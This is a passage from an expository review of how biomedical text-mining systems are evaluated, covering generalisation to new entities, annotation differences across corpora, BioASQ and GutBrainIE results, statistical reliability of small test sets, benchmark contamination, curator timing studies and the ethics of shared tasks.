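Kim and Kang (2022), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, divided the disease names in the BC5CDR test set into names that also appeared in training, new names for diseases that appeared in training, and names of new diseases. BioBERT found 93.3% of the names that appeared in training, 74.9% of the new names for known diseases, and 73.7% of the names of new diseases.

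A test's overall score therefore depends on its mix of familiar and new names. Suppose a system finds 93% of familiar names and 74% of new ones. If 70% of the names in a test are familiar, its recall is about 87%. The same system's recall is about 80% if only 30% are familiar.

COVID-19 was an extreme case. Kim and Kang tested BioBERT on 5,000 sentences that mentioned it, and the model found 45.7% of the mentions after training on the NCBI collection and 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. When they replaced "COVID-19" with "COVID" in the same sentences, the model recognised the disease well, so the unusual combination of letters, hyphen and number had caused much of the trouble.

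The model had also learned misleading patterns from the small training set. In that set, the word "encephalopathy" always came at the start of a disease name, so the model left "acute" out of "acute encephalopathy". Kim and Kang attributed 36 of the 100 errors they examined to such patterns. They adjusted the training to weaken the patterns' influence, and the model became better at finding new names, including COVID-19.

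### When the answer keys follow different rules

A system can score lower on another collection without making more mistakes, because the two collections may define the right answer differently. Kühnel and Fluck say that the NCBI and BC5CDR collections follow basically the same guidelines, but *Biomedical named entity recognition using deep neural networks with contextual information* reports, for example, that BC5CDR counts "pain" and "necrosis" as diseases while the NCBI collection does not. A system trained on one collection will lose marks on the other for labelling such terms as it was trained to.

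In Kühnel and Fluck's results on a collection about cancer, BioBERT trained on NCBI data found 79% of the disease names in the answer key, but its precision was only 50%. The key covers cancer-related terms, so the model probably lost precision by correctly finding other diseases.

The differences can be larger when systems must also link each name to a database record. Sänger and colleagues tested five ready-made tools on three collections that none of the tools had used for training. One collection's answer key linked "mouse" to the record for the house mouse, but the tool BERN2 linked it to a record for an unspecified mouse, and another tool, bent, linked it to the record for the whole mouse genus. Largely for this reason, their F-scores for species were only 14% and 10%, compared with 59% for the best tool. Many users would hardly notice this difference, but they would notice that bent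 linked every mention of the human gene BRCA1 to the equivalent gene in a capuchin monkey.

HunFlair2, the best tool overall, had an average F-score of 60%. Sänger and colleagues developed it themselves, though they tested it on the same unfamiliar texts as the others. They also compared their results with published ones. BERN2 had an F-score of 43.4% for chemicals in the new test, against a published accuracy of 96.6%, but the two tests involved different tasks. In the published test, BERN2 was given the names and only had to find the right records, while in the new one it had to find the names as well.

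Scores can even rise on unfamiliar data. The gene score of PubTator Central, another of the five tools, rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. In the new collection, 96% of the genes were human, compared with 48% in the old one, so the tool rarely had to determine a gene's species.

### Relations depend even more on the collection

Pyysalo, Airola and colleagues (2008), in *Comparative analysis of five protein-protein interaction corpora*, converted five text collections to a common format and ran RelEx, an advanced program for extracting protein interactions, on each. Its F-score ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. RelEx beat a naive method, which assumes that any two proteins in the same sentence interact, by an average of 13 points, but its own scores differed by an average of 19 points between collections. Results from different collections were therefore weak evidence of which method was better.

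Pyysalo and colleagues traced almost half of the variation to which proteins the annotators chose to mark. Some had marked every protein in a sentence, while others had mostly marked proteins that interacted. The more uninvolved proteins a collection includes, the more wrong pairs a system can propose. When the researchers removed the uninvolved proteins, the average difference between collections fell from 19 points to 11. The naive method then beat RelEx on four of the five collections, so the annotators' choice affected both the scores and which method won.

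Retraining a system for each test does not make its scores comparable. A team from Edinburgh and Stanford adapted the same name-finder to two early contests, and it scored 83.2% in BioCreative but 70.1% in BioNLP (Dingare, Nissim and colleagues, 2005, *A System for Identifying Named Entities in Biomedical Text*). The team blamed part of the shortfall on problems with the annotation.

Newer language models have not solved the problem. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) tested models that extract facts about people's lives and found that they transferred poorly even between similar collections. In some cases, a model given no training examples for the task did better than every model trained on a different collection. Models transferred better when their training data had been labelled by people rather than by a program. The texts were biographical, not biomedical, but the results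 suggest that a high score can still come from learning the peculiarities of one collection.

### BioASQ's new question writers

Each year, BioASQ's experts write new questions for its question-answering task, in which systems search for relevant papers and passages before answering. Retrieval scores were lower in 2026 than in 2025. Nentidis and colleagues suggest that this may be because new experts, who had contributed nothing to the training data, wrote 64% of the 2026 questions.

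Their report exaggerates the fall. It compares 0.142, which it calls the average top score for finding documents, with 0.323 in 2025, a drop of more than half. But in its own results, 0.142 is the mean score of all systems. The 2025 figures it quotes also differ from the results in *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025). To make the years comparable, the table below uses the mean of the four batches of questions in each year. Document scores are mean average precision, and passage scores are F-scores.

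| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, average system | 0.190 | 0.142 |
| Documents, top system in each batch | 0.343 | 0.241 |
| Passages, average system | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Passages, top system in each batch | 0.122 | 0.095 |

The top document score fell by about 30%, and the top passage score by about 22%. Both years' results are preliminary. The experts had not yet expanded the first answer key to include other relevant items the systems had found, so the final scores may be higher.

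In 2025, the top document score fell to 0.180 in the last batch, which the organisers had already linked to questions by new experts. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, systems had partly adapted to how a particular group of experts asks questions and chooses evidence. The new questions may also have been harder. Comparing the same systems on questions by old and new experts within a batch would help separate these explanations.

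Scores also varied greatly with the form of the question. In Phase B, systems receive papers and passages chosen by experts and need only produce the answer. The best systems in 2026 had perfect scores on yes/no questions in all four batches. On factoid questions, which ask for a single name such as a gene or disease, the top mean reciprocal rank ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. This measure gives a system 1 point if its first suggestion is right, ½ if its second is, and so on.

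A perfect score on yes/no questions does not show that a system can answer biomedical questions in general. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, while a factoid question may have thousands. The preliminary answer key may also lack acceptable synonyms for some factoid answers, which would make the factoid scores too low.

### One wrong answer out of seventeen

The perfect scores also come from very few questions. The 2026 batches contained 17, 21, 11 and 16 yes/no questions. A system that is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of correctly answering all 11 questions in the smallest batch. With dozens of systems, at least one could easily get a perfect score by luck, unless the systems tended to make the same mistakes.

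*Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models* (Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak, 2025) shows how much one wrong answer can affect a system's rank. In the first batch of the 2025 evaluation, their system based on Phi-4, a small language model, came 23rd out of 72 on yes/no questions with an accuracy of 0.9412, which corresponds to one wrong answer out of 17. The winners made no mistakes. Another of their entries using Phi-4 for these questions came first in the second batch, so neither rank was a reliable measure of how good the model was.

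Larger tests can have the same problem when scores are close. BioNNE-R, a 2026 BioASQ task, required systems to find 14 types of relation between biomedical terms. The best English entry, from the team ELiRF-UPV, scored 0.5060, and the runner-up, LODAC-NII, scored 0.5016. The official score was macro-F1, the average of the F-scores for each relation type, so a rare type counted as much as a common one. The gap of 0.0044 may therefore be unreliable even though the test had 8,350 relations.

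One of the 14 types had only 70 examples in the English test set. Finding five more of them would raise a system's recall for that type by 5/70, or about 0.071, and its average recall across all 14 types by about 0.0051, which is more than the gap between the top two scores.

A rough estimate of the sampling error, meaning how much a score would vary with another test of the same size, uses this formula:

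standard error of average recall = (1/14) × √[ Σ r(1 − r)/n ]

Here r is the recall for a relation type, n is the number of examples of that type, and Σ sums over all 14 types. If recall is about 0.5 for every type, the standard error is 0.008. A single system's average recall would typically vary by about 0.016 in either direction, nearly four times the gap. This is only a guide, because F-scores also depend on precision. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since relations in the same abstract are not independent.

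Comparing two systems on the same test removes some of this variation, because both face the same hard examples. But for a gap of 0.0044 to be significant at the usual 95% level, the two systems' errors would need a correlation of about 0.96, meaning that they were right and wrong about almost exactly the same relations. The order of the top two is therefore very weak evidence that the first is better, while the gap of 0.055 between the first and last English entries is much harder to attribute to chance. ELiRF-UPV came only fourth out of five in the Russian version of the task, and LODAC-NII came first.

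GutBrainIE, the BioASQ task on gut bacteria and brain disease, had an even smaller test set in 2025, with 40 abstracts containing 1,237 names (Martinelli, Silvello and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of GutBrainIE@CLEF 2025*). The four teams that did best at finding names had F-scores between 0.833 and 0.841. By the same kind of estimate, the standard error of one team's recall was about 0.01, so the test could not reliably separate them.

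In 2026 a system called TWIX led the same task with an F-score of 0.874, against 0.842 for the runner-up. A lead of that size on 80 abstracts with 2,850 names is unlikely to be due to chance. But its developers, Marco Martinelli and Laura Menotti, also helped to organise the task, and their knowledge of the data may have helped them even if they never used the test answers. The runner-up, NightSun, called its system "first-place" in its paper's title, which suggests that the organisers' entry may not have counted in the official ranking.

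### Changing the measure

A clear lead can also disappear when the scoring changes. *A realistic assessment of methods for extracting gene/protein interactions from free text* compared ABNER and BANNER, two programs trained on BioCreative data, on four other collections. With lenient matching of name boundaries, BANNER scored higher on all four, including a set of immunology articles where it led by 83.4 to 78.3. With strict matching, the scores on those articles fell to 53.9 for BANNER and 54.0 for ABNER.

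A similar reversal occurred in BioASQ's 2025 task on summarising clinical case reports. The organisers ranked teams by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a summary with that of a reference. They also reported ROUGE, which measures shared wording. Ranking by ROUGE instead would have swapped the top two teams in English and Spanish, but the winners in French and Portuguese would have stayed the same.

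The two results may both be correct, because different measures can capture different abilities. In another 2025 task, systems linked English biomedical terms to records in a large medical vocabulary. The winner's first suggestion was right 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the runner-up. But the runner-up's first five suggestions included the right record 84% of the time, compared with 80% for the winner. Software that links terms without human review needs its first suggestion to be right, but a person choosing from a short list may be better served by the runner-up's system.

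Human judges recognise a correct answer in unexpected words more reliably than automatic measures do. This matters especially for large language models because they often give a synonym or abbreviation of the expected answer, which an automatic measure may count as wrong, as *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (Laskar, Jahan and colleagues, 2025) explains. But human judging is slow and expensive, and BioASQ's results are preliminary at first partly because its experts' judgements take time. Laskar and colleagues tried eight language models as judges instead, but the models' accuracy was usually below 50%, so a ranking by such judges would not settle a dispute between two automatic measures.

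### Questions the model has already met

Large language models are trained on much of the public internet, which may include a test's questions or answers. If it does, the test is contaminated, and a model may reproduce a memorized answer that it could not have worked out. Outsiders often cannot check for contamination because they do not have the training data.

One way to detect the effect is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Their new set, GSM1k, had the same style and was meant to be equally difficult. Some models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, with accuracy falling by up to 13%. Harder problems should have lowered every model's accuracy, so the uneven losses suggest that some models had adapted to the old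 test, either because its problems were in their training data or because their developers had trained them on very similar ones.

In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues exposed a different fault in GSM8k by producing a cleaned version, GSM8k-Platinum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version. Once models get nearly everything right, many of their remaining "errors" may be faults in the questions or the answer key, and these can hide real differences between models.

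These faults can also make contamination more misleading. When the key is wrong, a model that has memorised it scores higher on that question than one that solves the problem correctly. The GSM8k-Platinum result does not show that this happened with Llama, but it is a reason to correct old tests as well as replace them.

Developers can inflate a score without seeing any test questions by choosing which results to publish. Cruz and Aji cite a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Some companies had tested up to 27 private versions before releasing the one that scored best. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

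### Why new questions help, and what they cost

A shared task with a fresh hidden test prevents much of this. If the organisers write the questions after a model's training has finished, the questions cannot be in its training data. If they keep the answers secret and allow few submissions, teams cannot gradually fit their systems to the test. BioASQ's 280 questions for 2026 were new in this sense. Its 5,729 older questions are available with their answers, and a model may have been trained on them, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of ability.

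The protection offered by a fresh test set does not last, because this year's test becomes next year's training data. It is also incomplete, because teams usually know the type of task in advance and can tune their systems for it. Cruz and Aji therefore want organisers to keep the task type secret too. A fresh test on the same kind of text also does not show whether a system will work on other kinds.

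New questions also make it harder to compare one year with the next, as BioASQ's retrieval scores show. Organisers can reduce this problem by running the same baseline every year. Pyysalo and colleagues recommended a similar approach for comparing collections, because a simple method's score roughly indicates how hard each one is.

GutBrainIE used the same baseline design for finding names in 2025 and 2026. The training set grew from 1,567 documents to 4,921, but the baseline's F-score rose only from 0.793 to 0.800. The best score rose from 0.841 in 2025 to 0.874 in 2026, when the organisers' own system came first. The best of the other teams in 2026 scored 0.842, which was 0.042 above the baseline, slightly less than the 2025 winner's lead of 0.048.

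## Do higher scores help the people the systems are meant for?

A system can score as well on new texts as it did in the evaluation without saving its users any time. Biocuration is a good test case because BioCreative's organisers intended the series from the start to help database curators, and several groups have since timed curators working with text-mining software.

### What a curator does

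*Textpresso Central*, a paper on a curation tool of that name, describes three main steps in curation: picking out papers worth curating, noting which kinds of information each one contains, and extracting the facts.

Curating a database of protein interactions is slow. The curator has to work out which proteins a paper is about and from which species, find their database identifiers, decide whether an experiment showed that they interact, and record the experimental method. *Benchmarking of the 2010 BioCreative Challenge III text-mining competition* (Chatr-aryamontri, Winter and colleagues, 2011) describes this work at two such databases, BioGRID and MINT. Papers seldom give unambiguous identifiers, and the evidence may be in a figure legend or a supplementary file. Some papers demonstrate an interaction without stating it, so the curator has to infer it from the experiment.

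Software can shorten only part of this. Suppose a paper contains ten facts worth recording and a system suggests ten, of which eight are correct. Its recall, precision and F-score are all 0.80. Working by hand, a curator needs 30 minutes to read the paper and 2 minutes to enter each fact, or 50 minutes in all. With the system, which enters a fact automatically once the curator approves it, the time is:

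time = reading + (suggestions × time to check each) + (missed facts × time to enter each)

The curator still has to read the whole paper to find the two missing facts. If checking a suggestion takes 1 minute, the total is 30 + 10 + 4 = 44 minutes, which saves 12%. If it takes 2 minutes, because the curator has to look up each protein again, the total is 54 minutes and the system slows the work down. A curator who skipped the reading and checked only the suggestions would finish in 10 to 20 minutes, but the database would miss a fifth of the facts. The F-score is 0.80 in every case, which illustrates Sparck Jones's distinction between what a system computes and what it does for its users.

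### Timing curators at work

Alex, Grover and colleagues (2008), in *Assisted Curation*, measured the time actually saved by curators at Cognia, a company recording protein interactions. Four curators worked on four papers under three conditions: with no help, with the output of a text-mining system, or with annotations by human experts, which stood in for the output of a perfect system. No curator saw the same paper twice, and the researchers did not tell the curators which kind of help they were getting.

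| Help | Records made | Average time per record | Time saved per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 312 seconds | – |
| Text-mining system | 141 | 243 seconds | 22% |
| Human annotations | 170 | 205 seconds | 34% |

Even human annotations saved curators only about a third of their time, presumably because the curators still had to read, make decisions and fill in forms. The system's annotations saved almost two-thirds as much time, although its F-score for finding interactions was only 0.52 even when it was given the correct protein names.

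These figures are rough. Without help, the standard deviation of the time per record was 327 seconds, more than the average, so a few very slow cases could account for much of the difference. The curators also made more records when they had help. Multiplying the number of records by the average time per record gives about 10.5 hours of work by hand and 9.5 hours with the system, so the total time seems to have fallen by only about 9%. A senior curator was still checking whether the additional records were good enough to keep. The curators were not convinced that either kind of help had made them faster.

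Alex and colleagues also tested whether the system with the best F-score was the most useful. One curator worked through ten papers, five with the name-finder tuned for recall and five with it tuned for precision. She then compared each version with the standard one, which the developers had tuned for F-score.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 73% | 75% |
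| Tuned for recall | 51% | 79% | 62% |
| Tuned for precision | 89% | 43% | 58% |

She tended to prefer the version tuned for recall, even though almost half of the names it marked were wrong. She skim-read papers, and the marked names helped her notice information she would otherwise have missed. Alex and colleagues suggest that a more meticulous reader might prefer higher precision. They did not time this experiment.

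Speed and preference can also conflict, so a company that chooses software by speed alone might pick the version its curators like less. The system sometimes labelled the same name as a protein in one sentence and a drug in another, which curators disliked. The researchers tried two remedies, each on five papers with one curator. The curator took 92 seconds per record when the system kept only the most frequent label and 128 when it applied every label throughout the paper, but considerably preferred the slower version. Each remedy was tested on different papers, so the remedy may not explain the difference in speed.

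Other studies have reported much larger savings. *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo*, which describes a later curation tool, cites a 70% reduction in workload for a database of molecular interactions, a 20% reduction in the time needed for FlyBase records, and an eightfold gain in efficiency from using Textpresso to curate nematode worm proteins. But Alex and colleagues point out that the 70% was an estimate and covered only the selection of documents. The FlyBase figure appears to come from experiments by Karamanis and colleagues with a single curator, who was at first unfamiliar with the prototype, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

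### Authors, curators and programs

The journal *FEBS Letters* asked some authors to write structured summaries of the protein interactions in their papers, since they should know better than anyone which interactions they had reported. In 2009, BioCreative II.5 compared the authors' annotations with those of professional curators and of text-mining systems from 15 teams. The systems had to rank articles for curation and identify the interacting proteins.

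Authors said the extra work took about an hour on average. They had the most trouble finding the right database identifiers for their proteins. Combining the authors' annotations with a system's gave better results than either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes. This suggests that a system could help authors find the identifiers.

However, the comparison measured accuracy and did not time authors or curators using the systems. The answer key was also not fully independent of the three groups being compared. The organisers created it by reconciling the annotations of the curators, authors and systems (Leitner, Mardis and colleagues, 2010). The *Overview of the BioCreative III Workshop* cites the results in support of using programs to assist human curators, a more modest aim than replacing them.

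### The interactive tracks

Until 2010, BioCreative scored systems without having anyone use them. BioCreative III added an interactive task where curators tried six systems through their web pages. An advisory group of curators and other users, some from drug companies, spent nine months helping to define the task. A system had to list the genes in a full article with their identifiers, most important first, and find articles about a given gene. Arighi, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *BioCreative III interactive task*, call the task a demonstration rather than a competition.

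The organisers chose difficult articles. One dealt with the human gene GLUT9 and mentioned only one other gene. Two curators working on it by hand took 15 and 27 minutes. With the three systems that listed two to four wrong genes, curators took 7 to 20 minutes. With the two that listed 15 and 42 wrong genes, they took 30 to 48 minutes, longer than by hand. The list with 42 wrong genes also contained both correct ones, so its recall was perfect, but its precision was only 0.05. Its errors included medical abbreviations such as MI and BMI, which are also gene names. Arighi and colleagues describe the times as only a rough indication.

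Low precision was a problem here, although the curator who skim-read articles in the earlier experiment had tolerated it. The difference may be due to how the systems displayed their output. A reader can ignore a wrongly highlighted word in an article, but has to examine a wrong entry in a list before deleting it.

Another article shows how a tool can make a record worse. The article introduced a new name for a gene in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists study, and most of the systems missed many of the plant's genes. One curator checked the system's list without adding the missing genes, and so left out three that the article was mainly about. The group later reviewed the case and agreed that those three genes belonged in the record. A study that measured only time would have counted this shortcut as a gain.

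The organisers planned a larger comparison for the 2012 workshop. According to BioCreative's *Track III systems*, curators would process about 25 documents by hand and about 25 with a system of their choice, recording the time taken and their opinion of the software. *An overview of the BioCreative 2012 Workshop Track III* (Arighi, Carterette and colleagues, 2013) stresses that curators' overall experience depended heavily on whether they could complete the task. They could rate a system highly for design and ease of use and still be dissatisfied with it. Because curators chose their own systems, they may have tended to test tools they expected to like.

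Nine teams and more than 50 curators took part in the next interactive track, at BioCreative IV in 2013. Arighi, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *BioCreative-IV virtual issue*, report that some systems made curation faster, but that curators' satisfaction did not always match the time saved. Some curators valued an interface because they thought it would make the work more enjoyable in the long run. Like the 2010 results, these findings are evidence that good software can help some curators with some jobs, but they do not establish a typical time saving for curators in general.

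### Choosing which papers to read

The value of a score also depends on the database when text mining is used to select papers, which looked like one of its more promising uses. In BioCreative III, systems had to decide from an abstract whether a paper reported protein interactions. Curators from BioGRID and MINT independently classified 200 of the same abstracts and agreed on 95% of them, so the question was fairly clear to experts. The *Overview of the BioCreative III Workshop* reports that the best systems still missed at least 43% of the relevant papers and judges them unsuitable for use without human curators.

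A database that aims to cover every relevant paper, as BioGRID had done for yeast, cannot accept such losses. But Chatr-aryamontri and colleagues observe that papers were appearing faster than all the interaction databases together could curate them. A team that can read only a fraction of the literature already misses many papers, so a list that ranks the most promising ones first may help it even if the system overlooks others. For such a team, accuracy at the top of the list matters more than overall recall. The two curation teams valued this kind of help, but found that automatic extraction of the facts themselves was not yet comparable with manual work.

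### The Gene Ontology task returns

The first BioCreative showed that systems were far from ready to assign Gene Ontology terms, and BioCreative IV tried the task again in 2013. Mao, Van Auken and colleagues (2014) report in *Overview of the gene ontology task at BioCreative IV* that few studies in the meantime had proved useful to real curators. They blame a shortage of training data showing which sentences supported an annotation, and too little contact between developers and curators.

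To address the first problem, the organisers worked with five databases, including FlyBase and WormBase, to supply more than 4,000 passages from 200 full papers. Each passage was the basis for an annotation. The cost had prevented anyone from releasing such a collection before. Seven teams then built systems to find relevant passages and identify the right terms for the genes in an article.

Mao and colleagues conclude that systems had improved over the previous decade but still needed much progress before they could help with curation. The comparison with earlier years is approximate, since the articles and training data had changed. More importantly, the improvement was measured only in scores. The organisers left the practical benefits of using the systems in real curation to future work, so the results did not yet show whether higher scores helped curators.

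### Adoption in databases

Some software written for the contests reached curators. Several interactive systems at BioCreative IV contained programs from earlier challenges, including GenNorm and GeneTUKit, which link gene names to identifiers. Developers could therefore reuse an entry, whether or not it had won, as one part of a more practical tool.

OntoGene, a text-mining system from the University of Zurich, is a clearer example. Its developers built it for the protein-interaction tasks of BioCreative II and II.5. When curators tried it in 2010, they liked its interface, ODIN, but complained about low recall and poor identification of species. The system was later adapted for RegulonDB, a database of gene regulation in bacteria. *Strategies towards digital and semi-automated curation in RegulonDB* describes new filters for finding relevant passages and forms that are partly filled in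 automatically. The paper's conclusions say the tool will reduce reading time, but give no figure.

BioCreative IV also tested whether a database could use programs without installing them. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which records how chemicals affect health, asked teams to put their name-finding programs online. Twelve teams provided 44 services. The best F-scores were 0.74 for chemicals, 0.61 for genes and 0.51 for diseases. Response times ranged from a fraction of a second to more than a minute per article, a difference that a curator waiting for results would notice but that F-scores don't measure.

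A tool can be adopted without succeeding in a contest. Several databases adopted Textpresso, which grew out of the needs of WormBase's own curators. Even after years of contests, a project may not find a suitable tool. *Automated PDF highlighting to support faster curation of literature*, which describes a project on Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, praises BioCreative for advancing the technology but reports that the project found no existing tool it could apply directly. The paper suggests that the project's needs were unusual and that turning a successful method into working software was difficult.

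Adoption shows that a team thought a tool was worth installing and maintaining, but not how much time it saves or whether the database becomes more accurate. A decision not to adopt a tool is equally hard to interpret. Netflix, for example, decided against using its prize-winning system partly because of the engineering work involved.

### Experts who ask the questions

Some organisers now involve experts throughout the scoring. In BioASQ's Synergy task, experts ask questions about medical topics that are still developing, without knowing whether the evidence can yet answer them. Systems search for papers and passages, and the experts judge which are relevant. When an expert decides there is enough evidence, the systems also submit answers, which the expert assesses. The process has four rounds, so teams can use the feedback to improve. Retrieval scores count only newly found material.

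This resembles real research more closely than a fixed set of questions does. In 2026, seven teams entered 18 systems, and the experts considered 66 questions on subjects such as cancer treatment and mental health. Nentidis and colleagues report that for 48 of these questions (73%), the experts judged at least one paragraph-length answer good enough to serve as the reference answer.

That is a demanding standard, and the people who wanted the answers judged them. But the 73% figure is based on the best answer from all the systems over several rounds. An expert using one system would probably get a reference-quality answer less often, and would have to recognise it without 17 others for comparison. The reported results also don't show whether the experts learned more, or learned faster, than they would have with an ordinary literature search.

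### Answers that readers can check

The 2025 BioGen track at TREC scored medical answers and their citations separately. In *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions from requests that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. One question was which tests could confirm a urinary tract infection. Systems had to answer in at most 250 words and could cite up to three papers per sentence.

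Experts first decided whether an answer was acceptable, meaning that it at least partly answered the question. They then judged whether each sentence was required, borderline, unnecessary or potentially harmful. Finally, they compared each cited paper with the sentence it was meant to support. One of the resulting measures is:

citation support rate = citations that support their sentence / all citations

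Experts fully assessed 17 sets of answers. In most sets, more than 90% of the answers were acceptable, and nine sets had no unacceptable answers. The quality of the citations varied far more. The table gives five examples, with support rates from the experts and from Llama 3.3, a large language model.

| Team and version | Acceptable answers | Support rate, experts | Support rate, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
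| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 86% | 97% |
| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 | 100% | 70% | 94% |
| uniud, run 1 | 97% | 29% | 77% |
| uniud, run 3 | 93% | 23% | 41% |

The last system in the table had the second-highest share of useful sentences of all 17, but more than three-quarters of its citations did not support the text. It might have served readers well if they wanted only an answer, but it would have been a poor tool for curators, who must record the evidence for every fact.

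Gupta and colleagues say that the automatic citation scores agree with the experts' judgements. Both rank the systems in roughly the same order, but the model gave a higher support rate than the experts in all 17 cases, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points. A team could use the automatic score to choose between systems, but it would be unwise to tell users that 77% of the citations were sound when experts accepted only 29%.

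An acceptable answer could also leave out a great deal. BioGen measured completeness by grouping similar sentences from all the systems and counting how many groups an answer covered. When the measure included only sentences that the experts considered required, the best system covered 45% of the groups. The grouping is automatic, so this figure is approximate. The experts judged the text on the public's behalf, and the track did not test whether the people who sent in such questions would understand the answers or make better decisions.

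### When accuracy predicts usefulness

Accuracy is a good guide to usefulness when errors are users' main obstacle. In the 2010 interactive task, most curators liked how the systems looked, but long lists of wrong genes slowed their work. Better gene identification would have helped them more than a better design. Accuracy matters even more when nobody checks the output, because every error then goes into the database.

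The F-score is a poorer guide to usefulness when other work takes up most of the user's time. In the experiment by Alex and colleagues, removing every error from the system's output would have saved a further 38 seconds per record, or 12% of the time needed by hand. A system that scored several points higher could have won a contest and saved curators only a few of those seconds. A faster way to read papers or fill in forms might have saved more time without changing the F-score.

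The score also has to count the errors that matter to a particular user. High recall suited curators who skimmed papers, but those who had to clear a list were better off with high precision. For a reader who wants to check a medical answer, the citations matter as much as the text. The top-ranked system can therefore be the most useful one for only some of these people, even if every score is correct.

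## Competition, openness and proposals to change the format

A winning system is of little use to curators or other researchers if its developers won't explain how it works or let others run it. Organisers hold shared tasks partly to spread good methods, but a team that hopes to win again next year has a reason to keep its best ideas secret. Researchers in language technology began to debate this conflict in 2017, and some have since proposed changes to the format.

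### Secrecy, resources and competing organisers

*Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) drew on studies of competition in other sciences. In genetics, for example, researchers competing for grants and publications had refused to share data and argued over who owned experimental materials. Parra Escartín and her colleagues expected the risk of such behaviour to be greater in shared tasks, which are competitions by design.

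Secrecy was one of their main concerns. Teams normally write a paper about their system, but they can describe it so generally that nobody could rebuild it. Some may do this to protect an advantage, and others because earlier papers were just as vague. Anyone comparing a new method with the old system then has to reconstruct the old one from an incomplete description. If the copy scores lower than the original, a missing detail may be the cause.

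Teams are even less likely to publish their failed attempts, so several groups may waste time on the same bad idea. A team that expects to do badly may withdraw, because finishing last is hard to explain to a funding agency. Companies may stay away for fear of damaging a product's reputation.

The paper also warned that well-funded groups have more computing power, and that organisers and annotators sometimes compete in tasks whose data they already know. It accepted that competing in this way can be justified, for instance when the organisers are among the few people working on a language.

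These were warnings about what could happen, and the paper reported no serious abuse. Some of its suggestions also conflicted. If organisers published only the top half of the ranking, weaker teams might be more willing to stay in, but the field would learn even less about what had failed. The paper also suggested publishing every score but leaving out the names of the teams in the lower half, which would avoid this problem.

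### Research before fairness

Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) replied in *Sharing Is Caring* that shared tasks exist to advance research and that competition is only a way to attract participants. They argued that when the two conflict, organisers should put research first, even if the contest becomes less fair.

To find out how common the problems were, they reviewed about 100 tasks held between 2014 and 2016. They compared teams' positions with this formula:

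normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

The winner gets 0 and the last team gets 1, so a team that comes third out of 11 gets 0.2.

| Teams | Number | Average normalised rank | Share that submitted a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No members from companies | 732 | 0.52 | 90% |
| Some members from companies | 85 | 0.22 | 95% |
| Only members from companies | 93 | 0.23 | 97% |
| Organisers' own teams | 56 | 0.08 | 98% |

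Teams with company members did much better than those without, possibly because they had more resources, more skill or both. They were also slightly more likely to submit a paper, although the figures don't measure how much the papers revealed.

Nissim and colleagues say that organisers competed in 5.8% of the tasks, but this seems to be the share of teams. The table lists 966 teams, of which 56, or 5.8%, were organisers' teams. In contrast, 5.8% of the tasks would be about six, and six tasks with an average of 3.5 teams each could not have included 56 organisers' teams. Organisers probably competed in a larger share of the tasks.

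The organisers' teams usually finished at or near the top. They may have done well because they knew the data or specialised in the problem. Nissim and colleagues suggest that the reason is the small number of entrants in such tasks, but normalised rank already allows for the number of teams, since a random order would average 0.5 with three teams or with thirty. Small numbers could explain the result only if organisers often had no rivals at all. Nissim and colleagues would let organisers compete as long as the published reports disclose it.

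In the 2013 translation task at WMT, Durrani and colleagues had the highest scores, partly because they used a computer with a terabyte of memory, which the other teams probably did not have. The extra memory raised their BLEU score by about 0.8%. A limit on memory would have made the ranking a fairer comparison of methods, but the field would not have learned how much the memory helped.

Putting research first was defensible here because the effect of the memory is known, so readers can allow for it when comparing the methods. If a team can't say how much its extra resources contributed, an unequal contest is worse for research as well as less fair, since nobody can tell whether the team won because of its method or its hardware.

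Nissim and colleagues' main proposal was a public track, in which teams could use any code, data or trained model if they released it afterwards. Teams that couldn't release what they used would enter a separate proprietary track. Many tasks already had a closed track, where teams could train only on the organisers' data, but this had become impractical because most of the best systems relied on components trained on other text. The 2013 CoNLL shared task on grammar correction had moved towards a public track by allowing outside resources only if they were publicly available.

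A public track would make systems easier to reproduce and give the next year's teams a more equal start. It would not remove differences in hardware, such as the terabyte of memory that the other WMT teams lacked. It also suits recent systems poorly, because contestants cannot release a language model that a company offers only as an online service. Many of the question-answering systems at BioASQ 2026 would have had to enter the proprietary track.

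Sharing methods can also benefit the intended users directly. The US National Library of Medicine has a program that suggests subject headings for new biomedical papers, and BioASQ used it as a baseline. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2018) reports that the library adopted some of the other teams' methods in 2013 and 2014 and said that its suggestions became 4.5% more accurate. The contest let the library compare its program with others, but the library could improve the program only because the teams explained their methods.

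### What 175 researchers said

Parra Escartín and colleagues ran an online survey from April to June 2017 to find out whether others shared their concerns, and published the results in 2021. Its 30 questions covered matters such as who should be allowed to compete, what teams should reveal, and how they prepared their systems. Of the 175 respondents, eight did not know what a shared task was, which left 167 sets of answers. At least 133 of these 167 people had taken part in a shared task, and 65 had organised one.

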